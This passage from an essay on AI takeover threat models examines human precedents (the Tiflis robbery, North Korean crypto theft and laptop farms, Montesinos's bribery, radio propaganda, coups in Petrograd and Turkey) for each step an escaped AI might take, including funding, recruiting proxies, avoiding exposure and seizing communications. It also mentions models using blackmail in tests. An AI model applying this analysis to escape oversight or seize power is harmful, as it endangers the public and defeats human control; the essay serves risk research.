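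If they are right, past coups are a poor guide to the most dangerous kind of future coup. The historical record is about winning soldiers over or keeping them in barracks. Nobody has taken power by replacing an army with machines, so a model could learn all of that history and still have little information about doing so.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, put more weight on the people involved. They study how AI agents that run a government's computers could together keep a civilian order to stop a program from taking effect, even if no single agent had the authority to do so. They do not call this a coup. They write that AI systems can contribute to one but "cannot make an event a coup by coordinating". Officials, commanders and operators would also have to go along with it, and someone would have to challenge the government and enforce a new authority. In their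 view, neither the challenge nor the enforcement happens "without a human political project".

Sahoo and Shenk use past coups to find out which conditions matter, without claiming that AI agents resemble officers. Research on Ghana found that officers acted according to which side they expected to win. During the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, the government could still communicate, so it could dispute the plotters' claim that they had already succeeded. In Myanmar in 2021, the military took power through its ordinary human chain of command, and control of communications helped it consolidate that power afterwards. For AI, these cases raise the question of whether a single information system could make a contested situation look settled.

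The two accounts differ mostly over how long people will remain necessary. Sahoo and Shenk describe a state that still needs people to enforce its orders, while Forethought considers what happens when it doesn't. If machines enforced those orders, AI systems could take control without anyone agreeing to it. Sahoo and Shenk might not count this as a coup, but it would still be a takeover. As long as armies consist mainly of people, though, an AI has to win some of them over, and there are many precedents for that.

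### Borrowing single methods

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) come closest to matching individual steps in an AI takeover with things people have done. They argue that an AI released without safeguards could use the methods of rogue states such as North Korea, which has stolen billions through hacking. The AI might go further by copying itself into scattered data centres, spending stolen money on larger projects, and using hacked cameras and private messages to blackmail its opponents.

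No rogue state is a precedent for an escaped AI copying itself. Theft by North Korea's hackers is only partly comparable to theft by an escaped AI, because the hackers steal for a government that already has territory and an army, which the AI would lack.

Hendrycks and colleagues also sketch what they call a simple path to catastrophe, in which the AI hacks humanoid robots and uses them to spread biological weapons, but they give no precedent for it. Elsewhere they describe a loss of control without theft or attack. Companies and armies gradually hand decisions over to AI because each handover saves time or money, until taking the decisions back would be too difficult. This scenario is much closer to AI 2027 than to anything North Korea does.

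A January 2026 essay, *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, is broader, but its comparisons are looser. It lists thirteen ways in which artificial superintelligence could go wrong and pairs each with cases where a similar pattern has already caused serious harm. This can make a danger seem less far-fetched, but a shared pattern isn't enough to work out which action to take next. How the essay was written is more relevant to the dispute. Its author had extensive help from an AI system and says the essay would have been impossible without it. So a current model can help find human precedents for what a dangerous AI might do, at least when asked.

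### The missing middle

Other critics think that takeover arguments don't explain how a very capable AI would defeat humanity. Chin observes that arguments for a sudden loss of control typically don't describe the physical route to catastrophe. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a related complaint about a story that does describe a route. He finds the causes it gives less plausible with each passage.

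Critics in online forums have raised more specific objections. New weapons need factories, materials and repeated tests as well as clever designers. The F-35 fighter, for example, took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production. Leaders such as Napoleon won followers partly through their presence and their victories, which an AI on a screen would struggle to imitate. It could use a human front man, but then it would depend on that person to keep its followers loyal. Authorities could also freeze its money.

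One reply is that an AI that improved itself fast enough would skip the intermediate steps, and that any guess about its technology would probably be wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares say something similar about Sable. The reply is consistent, but an AI that wins this way isn't following a human precedent, so the reply doesn't support the idea that a model could assemble a takeover from what people have already done.

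The step table partly supports the complaint. Karnofsky's 2022 essay has no entry in two of the rows, but the later stories have one in every row, so writers have since tried to fill in the middle. These stories are still vague about how an AI would develop, test and produce a new weapon. Clymer's is a partial exception because it has biotech companies do the laboratory work.

The conquistadors' example suggests how an AI could get around some of the manufacturing problem. Cortés gained an army of 80,000 by giving people who already had one a reason to fight beside him. Something similar happens in AI 2027 and AI Futures Project's later story, where governments put their own weapons under an AI's direction. An AI that gets existing weapons this way has less need to spend years developing new ones.

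But proxies can turn against whoever rules through them, as the critics say of front men. Pizarro's side ruled Peru through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca, who escaped, raised a rebellion and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. He failed to retake the capital, and the Spanish held on with their own soldiers. An AI that had only human proxies would have no comparable force to fall back on.

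## The historical record on raising money and buying people

An AI that works through human proxies has to find them and usually pay them. Political movements and governments have often stolen money to pay followers, buy weapons or win elections, but there are only partial precedents for stealing to keep an AI running on rented processors.

### Stolen money

On 26 June 1907, about twenty Bolsheviks with bombs and revolvers attacked a stagecoach that was taking cash to the State Bank in Tiflis, now Tbilisi. They killed around 40 people and escaped with between 241,000 and 341,000 rubles for the revolution. The range is wide because the bank wasn't sure how much it had lost. Stalin helped organise the robbery. An old school friend, who later said he had helped because he admired Stalin's romantic poetry, had access to the secret schedule through his job in the banking mail office and told Stalin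 when the money would arrive.

The robbery succeeded even though the authorities had received a warning and put guards on every corner of the square. Only about 91,000 rubles, between a quarter and two fifths of the stolen money depending on which total is right, were in small notes that could be spent easily. The rest were 500-ruble notes, and the police had their serial numbers. Lenin planned to have people cash them in several European cities at once, but Yakov Zhitomirsky, a Bolshevik doctor who had been a secret agent of the Russian police since 1902, heard of the plan and reported it. He also handed a senior police official twenty of the notes, which the plotters had given him. In January 1908 police in several countries arrested people who tried to exchange the notes. The Bolsheviks exchanged a few others and burned what was left.

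The Bolsheviks also lost support because of the robbery. A party congress had banned such robberies only weeks earlier, and the party's Tiflis committee expelled Stalin. By 1911 only about 100 Bolsheviks remained in the city. Japan's Communists fared even worse after three members robbed a Tokyo bank of 31,700 yen in 1932. The government used the trial to portray the party as gangsters, and the party collapsed.

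The 1907 Tiflis bank robbery is a full precedent for stealing to pay for a seizure of power, although the money did little to help the Bolsheviks take power ten years later. The robbery also hurt the Bolsheviks politically. That kind of damage might not affect an AI like Sable, which has no public following to lose, but it would matter a great deal to AI 2027's Agent-5, whose power depends on people's trust.

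Fraud can raise far more than robbery, at least for people who already run an organisation with a lot of money to steal. 1MDB was a state investment fund that Malaysia's prime minister, Najib Razak, set up in 2009. The US Justice Department says officials and their associates took more than $4.5 billion from it by 2015. About $681 million reached Najib's personal bank account shortly before the 2013 election, which his coalition won, and some of his money went to his party and its allies. When the transfers became public in 2015, he called the money a gift from a Saudi donor. He also replaced the attorney general, whose office was investigating, and his deputy, who had criticised him. He stayed in office for almost three more years.

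Najib could replace officials in Malaysia, but much of the evidence was abroad. A former employee of a company that had done business with the fund gave a British journalist a cache of the company's emails, and American investigators could trace transfers that had gone through US banks. Voters removed Najib in 2018, and he went to prison in 2022.

1MDB is a full precedent for using fraud to hold power. It is a poor match for Sable because Najib ran the government that owned the fund, while Sable defrauds banks as an outsider. Agent-5 is closer to Najib's position because its company has already put it in charge of the computers it wants.

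North Korea's hackers break into cryptocurrency exchanges from outside. On or about 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea two days later (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). That was equal to 22% of North Korea's gross domestic product in 2025 (Lee, 2026, *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say*). The FBI also blames the same hacking group, TraderTraitor, for stealing $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025.

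The running totals come from companies that trace cryptocurrency. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* counts 100 thefts since 2017, with $7.4 billion of the total taken in 2026. Five of the thefts account for $9.1 billion. Greig's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) reports that another firm, Chainalysis, puts the losses at more than $13 billion since 2021. The two counts can't both be complete, because the higher one covers the shorter period.

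Like the Bolsheviks, the hackers seem to have got in through an insider, though this one presumably did not know it. Binance first traced the theft to an engineer's laptop and then found other points of entry. Michael O'Loughlin, a business adviser whom Lee interviewed, said that compromising one person with the right access is sometimes enough.

The hackers then had the same problem as Lenin. The FBI published the addresses where they were keeping the money, much as the Russian police had circulated serial numbers, and asked the industry to block payments from them. But the hackers moved much faster than the Bolsheviks had. TRM Labs reported that most of the money left Binance in about 20 minutes, and the blockchain firm Elliptic found that it then passed through some 12,000 wallets, changing wallet every 25 seconds. Elliptic's co-founder thought this was ordinary automation supervised by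 humans, not the work of an AI agent. If so, an escaped AI would have a smaller speed advantage over human thieves than one might expect.

Companies froze about $2.7 billion, or a little over 40% of the total. The Justice Department has obtained authority to seize or restrain $1.2 billion of that, according to Greig's *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (2026). Returning money to its owner takes longer. The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) describes $28 million as the first major recovery, five weeks after the theft.

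The freezes may not have hurt North Korea much. Michael Barnhart, who has tracked its hackers for years, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen money to Chinese launderers in return for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the loss from any later freeze.

These thefts are a full precedent for stealing cryptocurrency to keep a government in power and pay for its weapons, but only a partial one for Sable's theft. The comparison that Hendrycks and colleagues draw between escaped AIs and North Korea is also weak here because being caught does North Korea little harm. The FBI named it within days, and its government carried on as before.

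### Hiring strangers

AI agents have begun to pay and deceive people, but humans have been hiring each other remotely for longer. North Korea has both supplied remote workers and hired people remotely. Thousands of its computer specialists work remotely for foreign companies under false identities, and the government takes much of their pay. Because American employers usually want staff in the United States, the workers also need Americans to help them appear to be based there.

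Christina Chapman of Arizona was one of these helpers. In 2020 someone she didn't know contacted her on LinkedIn and asked her to be the American face of a company. She hosted laptops that employers had sent to their supposed new staff, so that the workers abroad seemed to be logging in from her house. According to the Justice Department, the scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans, placed workers at 309 companies and brought in more than $17 million. A court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. The month before, the department had announced searches of 29 suspected "laptop farms" in 16 states.

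The scheme worked because each participant saw something fairly ordinary. Employers saw a qualified applicant with an American address, and Chapman mostly received parcels, kept computers switched on and handled paperwork. But the scheme left evidence in several places. Agents found more than 90 laptops in her home, some wages had passed through her bank accounts, and the tax authorities had records of income for people who had never earned it.

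This closely matches the remote jobs that Sable and U3 take, including the need for a human accomplice where an employer expects a physical address. It is a full precedent for earning wages under false identities to support a government, but only a partial one for an AI that needs the wages to pay for its processors. It is still a better precedent for that than a bank robbery, because wages arrive every month, as do bills for computers.

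Russia's intelligence services have hired strangers for more violent work. After European governments expelled hundreds of Russian spies in 2022, Russian handlers increasingly recruited people through messaging apps, often for a single job. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted 3 Russian attacks in Europe in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. The pay could be modest. Lithuanian prosecutors said two Ukrainian teenagers were to get €10,000 and a BMW for setting fire to an IKEA shop in Vilnius in May 2024.

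A British case shows how little control the handlers had. Dylan Earl, then 20, contacted someone on Telegram who worked for the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, and arranged an arson attack on a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. He and an accomplice found other young men to light the fire, so the people at the warehouse were two steps removed from the handler. Afterwards the handler complained that Earl had gone ahead without approval and said he couldn't be paid for it. Police found the messages, and in October 2025 a court sentenced Earl to 17 years.

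The handler had also advised Earl to watch *The Americans*, a television drama about Soviet spies, and use it as a manual. Earl had the show and a willing crew but still did the job badly, which is a small piece of evidence against the idea that people can learn such work from published stories.

Russia's campaign is a partial precedent for an AI that sends strangers to do physical jobs. The method is almost the same, since the recruit never meets the employer and usually knows little about the purpose. However, Russia wanted to frighten and weaken countries that support Ukraine, not to govern them. Most of what is known about the recruits comes from arrests and trials, which don't show what share of recruits the police never find.

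In 2004 Simon Mann, a former British special forces officer, tried to take over Equatorial Guinea, a small oil-rich state in West Africa, with hired men and failed. He planned to overthrow the president and install an exiled opposition leader. On 7 March, Mann was waiting in Harare to collect weapons when a Boeing 727 landed with more than 60 men aboard. Zimbabwean police arrested Mann and everyone on the plane. Equatorial Guinea arrested an advance party that was already in the country.

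The plot had leaked months earlier, and South African intelligence had warned the governments concerned. Mann needed investors, a weapons supplier, an aircraft, an advance party and dozens of soldiers, so many people knew at least part of the plan. From prison he wrote to his associates asking for "a large splodge of wonga", meaning money, and the letter helped investigators identify his backers. Mark Thatcher, the son of the former British prime minister, later admitted in a South African court that he had helped pay for a helicopter.

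Many of the soldiers said they thought they were going to guard mines in Congo. If that was true, Mann had misled his recruits much as U3 misleads its biotech employees. But a false explanation is harder to keep up when the work requires sixty armed men on one aeroplane. The North Korean and Russian schemes lasted longer partly because their recruits worked apart, on jobs that didn't depend on one another. A coup is hard to divide this way because its participants have to act together and then stay in place. The precedents are therefore strong evidence that remote hiring can work for single errands, but weak evidence that it could raise the armed force a takeover would eventually need.

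### What Montesinos paid

The most detailed record of what senior officials were paid in bribes comes from Peru, where the secret-police chief Vladimiro Montesinos ran the country in President Alberto Fujimori's name during the 1990s. Montesinos kept receipts, made people sign contracts and had the meetings filmed. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) used these records to compare the bribes he paid between 1998 and 2000, when he was trying to secure a third term for Fujimori.

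| Whom he paid | Typical price per month | Total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 |
| Legislators | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Owners of the main television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | Over $3 million |

Most senior judges got two or three times their official salary, though this figure is partly a guess because the records are incomplete. One legislator bargained for three weeks and got $50,000 a month.

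Television owners were richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars would hardly have tempted them. McMillan and Zoido doubt that this explains the whole gap, since several channels were deep in debt and needed the money. They give more weight to bargaining power. Fujimori's party held 51 of the 120 seats in Congress and needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to switch sides and another five to stay in their parties and inform on their colleagues. The party then had two more votes than it needed, so no single member could demand a fortune by threatening to leave.

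He needed every channel, because a single popular one could broadcast what all the others had agreed to hide. Each owner could therefore charge a high price.

Television also mattered because of what viewers learn about one another. A citizen who discovers that the government is corrupt will probably not protest alone. She has to expect others to join her, which means she has to believe that they know too. A broadcast tells everyone at once and lets everyone see that the others have been told. McMillan and Zoido put the argument in terms of *V*(*M*, *J*), the value to Montesinos of the control he has. *M* is 1 if he controls the media and 0 if he doesn't, and *J* is the same for the judges. They argue that

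$$V(1,1) > V(1,0) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad V(0,1) = 0$$

Controlling the media helped even without control of the judges, and controlling both helped more. Controlling only the judges was useless, because a free press could still bring down the whole scheme.

The prices are weaker evidence for this than they look. They depend on what Montesinos believed and what each seller could extract, which may differ from how much each institution constrained him. He certainly misjudged Channel N, which he never bribed. The cable channel had only tens of thousands of viewers and belonged to the family that owned the newspaper *El Comercio*, who may have valued their reputation too highly to sell.

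No court would enforce a bribe, so Montesinos needed other ways to hold people to their promises. He usually paid by the month, which gave people a reason to keep cooperating. His staff transcribed the news around the clock so that he could check whether the television channels were keeping their agreements. He talked constantly about friendship and teamwork. He also blackmailed people with films of their sexual affairs, some of which his agents had shot in a brothel. He ran death squads, but told a subordinate that killing a troublesome television owner would be madness. McMillan and Zoido suggest that he limited his use of violence because too much might have made others reluctant to deal with him.

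Montesinos's most reliable hold over people was his films of them taking money, because anyone who denounced him would also expose themselves. The films even protected him from Fujimori, who couldn't dismiss a man with so much evidence against the government.

But the tapes were just as damaging in anyone else's hands. At a press conference on 14 September 2000, an opposition congressman played one of Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. Nobody knows how it left Montesinos's office. Montesinos told the television owners to play it down and warned that they would fall with him, but Channel N showed it repeatedly. The other channels gave in and broadcast it too, perhaps because so many people already knew. Kouri said on television that the money was a personal loan, which probably made things worse. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax. More than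 1,400 people later faced criminal charges.

Montesinos is a full precedent for bribing legislators, judges and journalists to hold power, and for blackmailing officials. U3 blackmails officials in Clymer's story, and models have used blackmail in controlled tests. Montesinos is only a partial precedent for an AI that tries to bribe the same people from outside the government, because he had a secret state budget and could punish people who refused him. When Baruch Ivcher, who owned most of Channel 2, turned down $19 million and kept broadcasting investigations, the government revoked his citizenship and then took his company, because foreigners couldn't own channels. Montesinos also did much of his business in person, counting out the cash in front of the recipient.

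The money would be the easy part. His bribes to judges, legislators and television channels came to roughly $43 million a year, so the part of the Binance haul that nobody froze, about $3.6 billion, would have paid for them for more than 80 years. An AI that stole on that scale could afford to corrupt a government but might struggle to get anyone important to take its offer seriously. North Korea and Russia have shown that strangers will do errands for an unseen employer, but none of these cases shows a supreme court judge or a minister taking a bribe from one.

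### How the employers got caught

Informers did the most damage where many people knew the plan. Zhitomirsky belonged to the circle that Lenin trusted, and Mann's circle included almost everyone he needed to pay. An AI could avoid this by having its copies do the planning and telling human helpers very little. But helpers who don't understand a plan may ruin it, as Earl did when he acted early. Montesinos met television executives daily to decide what would be on the evening news, which he could hardly have done if they hadn't known what he wanted.

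Even if recruits are kept ignorant, a scheme is more likely to be exposed the more of them it has. Suppose that each recruit has a 2% chance of exposing the scheme in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one exposes it that year is about 18% with ten recruits and about 87% with 100. An AI could talk to thousands of recruits at once, and if it did, some of them would almost certainly go to the police or make a careless mistake. It would have to ensure that losing one recruit didn't lead investigators to the rest. Russia manages this fairly well with its saboteurs, who often know their employer only as an account name.

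Payments are probably a bigger problem for an AI than for people. Montesinos handed over bags of cash, and the Bolsheviks could at least spend their small notes. An AI can't handle cash itself, so its money has to pass through banks, exchanges or human helpers, all of which can keep records or refuse to cooperate. It could sell stolen money to launderers at a discount, as North Korea does. But the launderers might keep the money without paying, and an AI with no gunmen or courts behind it would have little way to punish them. Montesinos dealt with a similar problem by paying in instalments, and an AI could do the same.

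Montesinos chose to film his bribes, while Earl and Chapman left records because they couldn't do the work without messages and bank transfers. An AI that recruits people online would also leave records it couldn't avoid, since every offer it makes exists in writing on someone else's phone. It would have the same reason as Montesinos to keep compromising material, and the same risk of exposure if somebody copied it.

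All of this knowledge comes from schemes that failed or at least came to light. McMillan and Zoido could reproduce a television channel's contract word for word because the regime had collapsed. Researchers have no such documents from corrupt networks that never leaked, so a person or model learning about bribery from the written record learns mostly how it goes wrong. This might help an AI avoid familiar mistakes, but it gives the AI little idea of how often bribery succeeds, and so a poor basis for judging when the risk is worth taking.

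Exposure also harms some employers more than others. It ended Montesinos's career because Peruvians could remove the government he depended on, and it ended Mann's plot because the police were waiting at the airport. It hasn't ended North Korea's thefts, because nobody can arrest the government behind them. An AI on rented processors is much more vulnerable than any of them, since the company that owns the machines can switch it off as soon as someone works out what it is. To survive discovery as North Korea does, it would need copies that nobody could reach or a government willing to protect it.

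## The historical record on propaganda, seized infrastructure and delegated power

An AI that needs a government on its side could sway the public, seize the systems officials use to give orders, or become so useful that officials hand their work over to it. People have gained power in all three ways, though some precedents are much closer to the takeover scenarios than others.

### Radio and the Nazi vote

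Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, claimed in August 1933 that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and historians disagree about whether he was right. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues tested the claim against election results in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015).

Adena and colleagues used two abrupt changes in what German stations broadcast. Until 1929 the programmes were mostly music, lectures and plays. Then the government added political news slanted in its own favour and kept the Nazis and Communists off the air. At the end of January 1933 President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor, and the Nazis controlled the stations for the five weeks before the next election. Only people within range of a transmitter could hear the broadcasts, so the researchers estimated the signal in each locality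 and compared how the Nazi vote changed in places with and without radio.

Radio reduced the Nazi vote while the party's opponents controlled broadcasting, and increased it after the Nazis took over. In September 1930 the party won 18.2% of the vote, but would have won an estimated 22.3% without radio. In March 1933 it won 43.9%, compared with an estimated 41.0% without radio. That estimated 2.9-point boost was about a quarter of the party's gain since November 1932.

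The Nazis were also arresting Communist leaders and attacking Social Democrats' meetings at the time. This terror reached places with and without radio, so comparing them should remove most of its effect. The radio effect is modest, but without it the Nazis and their nationalist partners might have fallen short of a majority in March. The partners won 8%, which brought the two parties' share to just under 52%.

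Even so, radio can't explain how Hitler became chancellor, because the Nazis had no access to it until he took office. Radio's effect also depended on what listeners already believed. Later Nazi broadcasts increased denunciations of Jews in places with a long history of antisemitism and reduced them in places without one. Adena and colleagues measured that history partly by whether locals had attacked Jews during the Black Death.

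### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

In 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority organised the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. The country's most popular radio station, RTLM, called for the extermination of the Tutsi and made clear that nobody would be punished for killing them. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimated how many people the station's broadcasts drew into the killing.

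Rwanda is so hilly that one village may receive a radio signal that the next can't, for reasons unrelated to politics. Yanagizawa-Drott compared RTLM reception in each village with the number of residents whom the courts later prosecuted for violence, about 509,000 in all. Where RTLM coverage was one standard deviation higher, participation was 12–13% higher. Reception of another station, which did not call for killing, made no difference. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes 51,000 perpetrators, about 10% of the total, to RTLM.

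Much of the effect seems to have been indirect. RTLM added about 6,000 members to organised militias in villages that could hear it and 16,000 through its influence on neighbouring villages. Interviews with perpetrators suggest this happened because the station won over a few local leaders, who then recruited other people face to face.

Other researchers doubt the size of the effect. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that reception is a poor measure of listening. In the median village the signal covered only a tenth of the area, but Rwandans often gathered where reception was good. Danning's summary for FIRE, *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that 'hate speech' causes violence*, mentions a militiaman who listened on the roof of his shop and then climbed down to tell people what he had heard. Danning also found that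 the statistical model predicted the violence almost as well without reception.

The prediction test could miss a real effect. Villages differ in so many other ways that a cause accounting for a tenth of the participation might add little to a prediction. Danning accepts that the result doesn't prove RTLM had no effect. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, also has a stake in the answer.

*How Radio Affects Violent Conflict* (Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton, 2024) poses a more serious challenge. It uses better measures of radio coverage and participation in the violence and finds no significant link between them, but it does find that violence was more likely to start immediately in areas that RTLM reached. *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019) also finds only "marginal and conditional effects". The safest conclusion is that RTLM helped people who were ready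 to kill to start at the same time, and that nobody knows whether it led many others to kill.

### When persuasion does most of the work

These studies are evidence against any scenario in which an AI persuades a hostile public to surrender. The measured effects are a few percentage points of a vote or a tenth of participation (a disputed estimate), and they are largest among people who already agreed with the message. Both stations also broadcast on behalf of governments. RTLM's broadcasts included a promise of impunity, which an AI outside government couldn't credibly make.

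AI 2027 fits the evidence better, because many of the officials Agent-5 lobbies already believe it is trustworthy, and they also have to worry about China, jobs and the opposition party. Agent-5 only needs a few well-placed people to keep believing what they want to believe.

The Nazi campaign of 1933 is a precedent for using broadcasts to extend power one already has, but only a partial one for Agent-5, which holds private conversations and can adjust what it tells each person. Radio studies can't show how much more effective this is than broadcasting, but experiments on AI persuasion can help.

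### Why plotters seize the radio station

Broadcasting matters differently during a coup, when the audience is the army. Edward Luttwak's handbook *Coup d'État* first appeared in 1968, and both plotters and security services have studied it since. In the revised edition, Luttwak (2016) calls a coup a form of politics that needs guns "as an aid to persuasion" and rarely succeeds if the plotters use them much. He defines a coup as infiltrating a small but critical part of the state and using it to cut the government off from the rest. Telephone exchanges are an obvious target because seizing them can keep ministers from sending orders to loyal troops.

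Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) gives a different reason for seizing communications. Singh studied every known coup attempt between 1950 and 2000 and interviewed participants in Ghana at length. He concludes that a coup is a coordination game, a situation where everyone has an incentive to do what the others are doing (Good Authority, *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Most officers want to avoid a civil war and end up on the winning side, so they back whoever they think the other officers will back.

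Suppose an officer scores 1 for ending up on the winning side, −1 for staying loyal to a government that falls, and −3 for joining a coup that fails, because governments usually punish failed rebels harshly. Let *p* be the chance of success he gives the coup and *v* the value he puts on loyalty for its own sake. He does better by joining if

$$p > \frac{4+v}{6}$$

An officer who doesn't care who governs (*v* = 0) will join once he thinks the coup has more than a two-in-three chance of succeeding. If *v* is 1, the chance must be better than five in six. If *v* is 2 or more, he won't join however likely success looks. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Singh advises plotters to announce that they have already won and not to spend airtime on their grievances. The announcement raises *p* for every officer who hears it, and each of them knows that the others are listening too.

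Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took, so he treats *v* as small. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, thinks this reflects the cases Singh chose, seven of which were from Ghana. In Tokyo in 1936, rebel officers seemed to be gaining support until the emperor ordered the army to suppress them. No one whose support the rebels needed could then back them, because they all regarded the emperor's authority as divine. In Berlin in July 1944, officers who opposed Hitler expected soldiers to obey them only if he was dead. The plotters failed to take the radio stations, and once Goebbels announced on air that Hitler had survived, even their supporters began to desert them.

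Singh also found that coups led by generals succeed more often than coups led by junior officers, and attributes this to generals' greater credibility. Mitchell Sutton, in a 2016 review of *Seizing Power*, points out that generals also command more troops, so the same pattern would appear if force decided the outcome.

An AI with no rank would start at a disadvantage on either explanation. It might make up for this by imitating a general, as U3 does when it orders an American ship to strike. But a coup is much harder to carry out this way than a single false order, because officers who wonder what their colleagues will do can telephone them.

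### Petrograd, 1917

The Bolshevik seizure of Petrograd, Russia's capital, shows how much plotters can achieve by taking communications. The Bolsheviks acted through the Military Revolutionary Committee of the city's soviet, an elected council of workers and soldiers. The committee's official purpose was to defend the city, but in the days before the coup it sent commissars to the regiments and told soldiers to ignore any order it had not approved.

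On the night of 24 October, by the calendar Russia then used, and the following morning, its men occupied the telegraph office, the post office, railway stations, the State Bank and the telephone exchange. They met little resistance and cut most of the lines to the Winter Palace, where the government was meeting. At about ten in the morning Lenin announced that the government had fallen. But the ministers were still in the palace, where the Bolsheviks arrested them some sixteen hours later.

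Most of the garrison of well over 100,000 soldiers did nothing. The prime minister, Alexander Kerensky, left the city to find loyal troops but could gather only a few hundred Cossacks, whom the Bolsheviks soon stopped. Lenin's announcement was false when he made it, but it became true partly because so few people resisted.

The buildings the Bolsheviks seized in 1917 were less useful without the people who worked in them. Many telephone operators walked out, and State Bank officials refused for weeks to give the new government money. An AI that could run the telephone exchange and the bank without staff would not have this problem, but there was no parallel to that in 1917.

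Petrograd is a full precedent for taking over communications to win a coup, but only a partial one for doing so over a network, because the Bolsheviks sent armed men to each building. They had already won over much of the garrison by talking to soldiers and working through an institution the soldiers trusted, and the occupations that night would probably have failed without this support.

### Turkey, 2016

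The officers who tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan on 15 July 2016 followed much of the same plan. They put tanks on the streets, blocked bridges over the Bosphorus and took over the state broadcaster, where a newsreader announced that the armed forces were in charge. But they failed to capture Erdoğan, who soon appeared by video call on the private channel CNN Türk, with a presenter holding the phone up to the camera, and asked people to go out into the streets. Crowds surrounded the tanks, all the main opposition parties condemned the coup, and it collapsed by the next day. About 250 people died resisting it.

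In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook*, an interview from that month, Singh blamed the coup's failure on how the plotters carried it out. They silenced CNN Türk only after Erdoğan had used it. They also had the newsreader deliver an anonymous statement, which suggested that no general was confident enough to show his face. Singh contrasted this with Spain in 1981, when King Juan Carlos went on television in military uniform to oppose a coup and defeated it.

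Orbach draws the broader lesson that no one can silence every channel in a modern country. Luttwak agrees that seizing "the radio station" gains plotters little now that there may be a dozen stations and people get much of their news from social media. Singh is less sure that social media makes a fundamental difference. He says it spreads information quickly but privately, so a reader doesn't know who else has seen a message.

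An AI that talks to officers one at a time could tell each of them that the others had already agreed, but none of them would have heard the others being told. For a coup, one public broadcast by a known general might be more useful than thousands of such conversations. Officers who all trusted the same AI adviser might be an exception, because each could guess what it was telling the rest.

### How often coups succeed

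Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, compiled the standard list of coups. Their list covers illegal and open attempts by soldiers or other members of a state's elite to remove its chief executive. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

*Coups and regimes* counts 491 coup attempts since 1950, about half of them successful, and *Leadership Transitions and Survival* counts 245 removals of leaders between 1950 and 2024. Those totals do not cover every recent case. Powell and Thyne have tentatively added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and expect to make substantial revisions soon. There were about 12 attempts a year in the 1960s, whereas On the Media put the number at three or fewer in 2016.

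The even odds may overstate an AI's chances because they come from a select set of attempts. Failed plotters face prison, exile or death, so people mostly try when they expect to win. Nearly all plotters are also insiders. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) finds that soldiers lead most coups, with high-ranking officers the largest group, and that civilians lead only a few. Simon Mann's plan to invade Equatorial Guinea with hired men would not belong on the list of coup attempts. A coup also counts as a success after seven days in power, which is a low bar for an AI that intends to keep control permanently.

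### What happened to people who used the handbook

Luttwak's handbook bears directly on whether an agent can learn from text how to take power. Its use is documented in two coups in the Philippines, but the earliest use with firm evidence was in Morocco. In August 1972 air force jets fired on King Hassan II's airliner, reportedly on the orders of his defence minister, Mohammad Oufkir. The airliner landed safely, loyal troops protected the king, and Oufkir was dead by the end of the day. Investigators found a heavily annotated copy of the handbook's French edition in his study.

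One failure doesn't show that the book is useless, but Oufkir failed even with the book and more practical experience of the Moroccan state than almost anyone.

Security officials from several countries have told Luttwak that his book also helped inspire their precautions against coups. The most important precaution is to split the armed and security forces into separate bodies, so that no commander has a monopoly of force. Another is to have several spy agencies that watch the forces and one another. In 1977, at American urging, South Korea instead merged three military security services into one to improve their coordination against the North. Two years later, the merged service's commander, Chun Doo-hwan, used it to seize power after the president's assassination.

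A government that put one AI model into all its services would repeat South Korea's mistake, because the same model would advise every service even if each kept its own commanders and uniforms.

### Taking infrastructure from a distance

The closest precedents for an AI without soldiers are cyberattacks by states. On 23 December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in western Ukraine for several hours, and a year later another attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. American prosecutors have charged Russian military intelligence officers over both. Ukrainian engineers restored the power by switching equipment back on by hand.

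These attacks are partial precedents, because Russia was trying to harm and intimidate Ukraine and did not gain control of anything. An attack on 24 February 2022 is closer in purpose to a seizure of power. About an hour before Russian troops invaded, hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems, including some that the Ukrainian military relied on. Western governments blamed Russia, which was trying to overthrow the government in Kyiv. President Zelensky was still able to film himself in the street with his ministers, and the video had much the same effect as Erdoğan's call.

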